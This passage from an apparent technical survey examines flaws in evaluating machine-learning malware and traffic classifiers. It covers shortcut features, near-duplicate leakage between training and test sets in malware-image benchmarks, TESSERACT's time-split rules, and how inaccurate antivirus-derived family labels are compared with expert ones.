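Jacobs and colleagues removed those bits and retrained the model, then kept removing whichever inputs mattered most. When only the options field of one header remained, the F1 score was still 0.990. If the score stays high after ablation, the data may contain many shortcuts, so the deleted inputs were not necessarily harmless.

One shortcut closely resembles the blank family field. When a connection had fewer than five packets, the software filled the unused inputs with −1. Most port scans in the training data had only one packet, so the model recognised them by the missing second packet. On a university campus network, most port scans did have a second packet. The model's F1 score there was 0.130 for port scans and zero for denial-of-service attacks. The campus labels came from another automatic detector, Suricata, and may contain errors, but these would have to be extremely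 common to explain such a large drop.

Blanking can also miss a shortcut if the evaluator changes too few inputs. Another model separated VPN traffic from other traffic using the first 784 bytes of each connection. Trustee reproduced its classifications with a decision tree that used only three bytes, but altering those bytes left the model's F1 score at 0.955 because it could still use other shortcuts. Altering the first 64 bytes cut the score to 0.734, and altering the first 128 cut it to 0.398.

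Better data can remove some of these shortcuts. *In Search of netUnicorn* used Trustee over three rounds of data collection. In the first round, the researchers found a shortcut based on the time-to-live field. In the second, they found another based on a field that records how much data a machine is ready to receive. After the third, they found no obvious shortcut.

### Duplicates in malware-image benchmarks

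A clean set of columns does not help if the test set contains copies of training files, because the model can then output the labels it memorised. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, October 2026) looked for such copies in ten datasets that present programs as pictures. Most turn each byte into a grey pixel and arrange the pixels in rows. Image classifiers then predict the malware's family or type, and papers commonly report accuracies of 97% to 99%.

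Larson and Leach compared the images' decoded pixels and their perceptual hashes, which are 64-bit fingerprints that change only slightly when an image changes slightly. They treated two images as near-copies if their fingerprints differed in at most four bits. In the datasets' published splits, 50.6% of test images in MaleVis, 40.7% in MalNet-Image and 36.2% in a smaller version, MalNet-Tiny, had a copy or near-copy in the training set.

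MalNet's creators had removed files with repeated hashes, the usual precaution against duplicates, but 14.9% of MalNet-Tiny's test images were still identical to a training image, pixel for pixel. This can happen when two Android apps have the same code but different signing certificates, because their hashes differ while images made from their code are the same. In MaleX, a dataset of Windows programs, 17,317 images belonged to groups of identical images that included both malicious and benign programs, so no classifier that sees only the image can label all of them correctly.

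To measure the effect on accuracy, Larson and Leach trained image networks on seven datasets. They first split each one at random, then kept one image from each group of near-copies and split it again. The accuracies for one network, ResNet-50, were:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Random split | Near-copies removed | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | One antivirus product | 99.61% | 99.11% | 0.49 ± 0.57 |
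| Dumpware10 | One antivirus product | 97.98% | 96.69% | 1.30 ± 1.44 |
| MaleVis | One antivirus product | 96.40% | 90.28% | 6.12 ± 2.45 |
| MalNet-Tiny | VirusTotal, through a naming tool | 78.73% | 70.28% | 8.44 ± 1.93 |
| Virus-MNIST | Clustering | 92.30% | 87.05% | 5.25 ± 2.03 |
| AndroDex | How the dataset was built | 96.31% | 92.66% | 3.65 ± 1.00 |
| MOTIF | Expert reports | 63.43% | 52.91% | 10.52 ± 2.23 |

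Accuracy fell clearly on five of the seven. Removing near-copies also shrinks the training set, but this does not explain the fall, because accuracy did not recover when Larson and Leach put back copies of training images without adding copies of test images. Within a single random split of MalNet-Tiny, after adjusting for differences between classes, the network was also about 21 points less accurate on images without a near-copy in training than on those with one.

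The amount of duplication alone does not predict the drop in accuracy. Larson and Leach describe Malimg as having little or no leakage, but by their count about 33% of its test images have a near-copy in a random training set. Accuracy on Malimg probably stayed high because the task is easy. A simple tree model using 32-by-32-pixel thumbnails classified 98.4% of the images correctly.

Virus-MNIST has a more basic problem, because its ten classes came from k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a chosen number of groups by similarity. When Larson and Leach ran k-means again on the raw bytes, they recovered 77% of the published labels. The adjusted Rand index between the new clusters and those labels, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69. A network that scores 92% on this dataset has largely learned to imitate a clustering algorithm, so its score does not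 show that it can recognise malware families.

Removing inputs would not fix the problem when the label comes from the same bytes the classifier reads, because those bytes are legitimate inputs and exist for every new file. Only tracing the label to its source would reveal the problem, so the first step of an audit has to cover the label as well as the input columns.

Converting files to pictures can also create near-copies. Pictures of the files in MOTIF contained 19.7% near-copies, while EMBER's static features for the same files contained 2.2%. Removing the near-copies from the static features did not lower accuracy. In a separate comparison, tree models using the static features reached 73.93% accuracy, compared with 63.63% for ResNet-50.

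Larson and Leach found that changing the row width of Dumpware10 images between training and testing lowered average accuracy from 96.84% to 76.31%, even though the bytes were the same. Training on all four widths together prevented this drop, with at least 98.22% accuracy on each.

They recommend checking for duplicates in the data the model receives, training on several widths, and reporting a non-image baseline. For a table of static features, checking for duplicates means comparing rows as well as file hashes.

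### Time order and the share of malware

Near-copies often appear within weeks of each other, so splitting files by date removes many of them. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) turned this and related precautions into rules for testing malware classifiers. An extended version by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), also titled *TESSERACT*, tests the rules on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018.

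The rules are:

- Every training file must be older than every test file: time(*a*) < time(*b*) for each training file *a* and test file *b*.
- In each test period, the malicious and benign files must come from the same span of time.
- The share of malware in the test must be close to its share in real use, which Kan and colleagues put at about 10% for Android apps of that period.

Two detectors, Drebin and a neural version called DeepDrebin, had these F1 scores:

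| Training and test files | Share of malware in both | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 90% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Random split | 10% | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Training files older | 90% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Training files older | 10% | 0.47 | 0.36 |

A larger share of malware in the test set raises F1 because it raises precision, as in the tests on EMBER2024. For example, a detector that catches 60% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of benign apps has an F1 score of 0.59 if 10% of the test apps are malicious, and 0.75 if 90% are.

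The second rule guards against a classifier that learns to tell old apps from new ones. For example, if all the malware predates a new Android function, any app that uses the function looks safe. Breaking this rule does not always raise the score. When Kan and colleagues took malicious and benign apps from different periods, Drebin's F1 score was 0.30, compared with 0.47 when they followed all three rules.

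None of the rules would catch a leaked family name, because they cover which files go into the test but not the columns. They also don't specify when the labels should date from, which Miller and colleagues had found to matter more than the order of the files. The software that Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) describe in *Enabling Fair ML Evaluations for Security* requires one timestamp per file. It would also need the date of each verdict to enforce label timing.

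TESSERACT's dataset also leaves out apps with one to three detections, about 9% of the source collection. Kan and colleagues excluded them to get more reliable labels, but those apps may include some of the hardest cases.

### Replacing scanner labels with expert ones

No choice of test files can correct a label that scanners got wrong. For family names, expert reports offer a partial remedy, and they also show how often the automatic tools fail. *AndroTruth* covers 8,172 malicious Android apps from 187 families, with names taken only from technical reports. It compares those names with the output of one scanner and two naming tools:

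| Source of name | Apps given a name | Correct among named apps | Correct among all apps (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 95.6% | 44.8% | 42.8% |
| AVClass2 | 90.7% | 57.5% | 52.2% |
| ClarAVy | 95.4% | 62.9% | 60.0% |

AVClass2 and ClarAVy gave the same wrong name to 25.38% of the apps that both tools named. Some of these apparent errors may arise because experts do not always agree on the boundaries between malware families.

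Results on MOTIF's Windows malware are similar. Joyce and colleagues found that 18.64% of its scan reports lacked the correct name, so a tool that only chooses among names in the reports cannot exceed 81.36% accuracy. They also found that a majority vote was 62.10% accurate, but that figure excludes 1,198 files for which no name had a majority. If those count as failures, the vote named 1,178 of 3,095 files correctly, or 38.1%, which is worse than AVClass's 46.78%.

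Other tools and settings do not eliminate labeling errors. *ClarAVy* (2025) reports that changing AVClass's settings improved its accuracy on MOTIF by 2.68 points, and that another naming tool, Euphony, labeled only 29.23% of the files correctly. Euphony also produced MalNet's labels, though its error rate may differ there because MalNet contains Android apps and MOTIF contains Windows programs. Removing duplicates from MalNet would not correct any wrong labels on the remaining files.

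Joyce and colleagues also explain why AVClass had looked better in earlier tests. Two of the reference datasets, Drebin and Malheur, got their labels from a majority vote of antivirus engines. AVClass uses a similar vote, so it scored well partly because it repeated the method that had produced the reference labels.

Classifiers inherit these errors. *AndroTruth* reports that one family classifier agreed with the experts on 96.66% of test apps when it trained on expert names, but on only 59.72% when it trained on ClarAVy's. The second figure is almost exactly the share of apps that ClarAVy names correctly. A classifier can average out random errors, but it learns consistent ones as if they were correct. On a slightly different set of apps, the classifier was 88.05% accurate after training on expert names with random errors added at ClarAVy's error rate, compared with 62.18% after training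 on ClarAVy's real labels.

ClarAVy also gives a confidence score, which lets researchers drop doubtful names. With a cut-off of 0.6, the classifier's accuracy rose to 85.01%. *AndroTruth* says this keeps about 60% of the samples, but that is 60% of the 4,421 apps left after a looser cut-off. The 2,662 that remain are only a third of the full collection. Filtering works better when researchers only need to group related apps. At the same cut-off, groups learned from ClarAVy's names were almost as accurate as groups learned from expert names.

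Expert labels take far longer to produce than antivirus-derived labels and cover far fewer files. Joyce and colleagues read thousands of reports but could use only 644. These identified 4,369 malicious files, of which the team could obtain 3,095 in the Windows format. AVClass supplied family names for 485,000 files in EMBER's second edition. Analysts also tend to write reports about malware they find interesting. Nearly a third of MOTIF's files come from groups or campaigns linked to targeted attacks, while adware is rare.

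Many expert labels arrive too late to test classifiers on current malware. For 28.34% of the apps in *AndroTruth*, the expert report came out more than a year after someone first submitted the app to VirusTotal. The experts also aren't fully independent of the scanners, since many work for antivirus companies and may use the same tools.

MOTIF and AndroTruth contain only malware. Researchers can use them to check family names and to find malware that scanners miss, but not to measure how often a detector wrongly flags harmless files. To measure that, they need benign files whose labels do not depend on scanners finding nothing.
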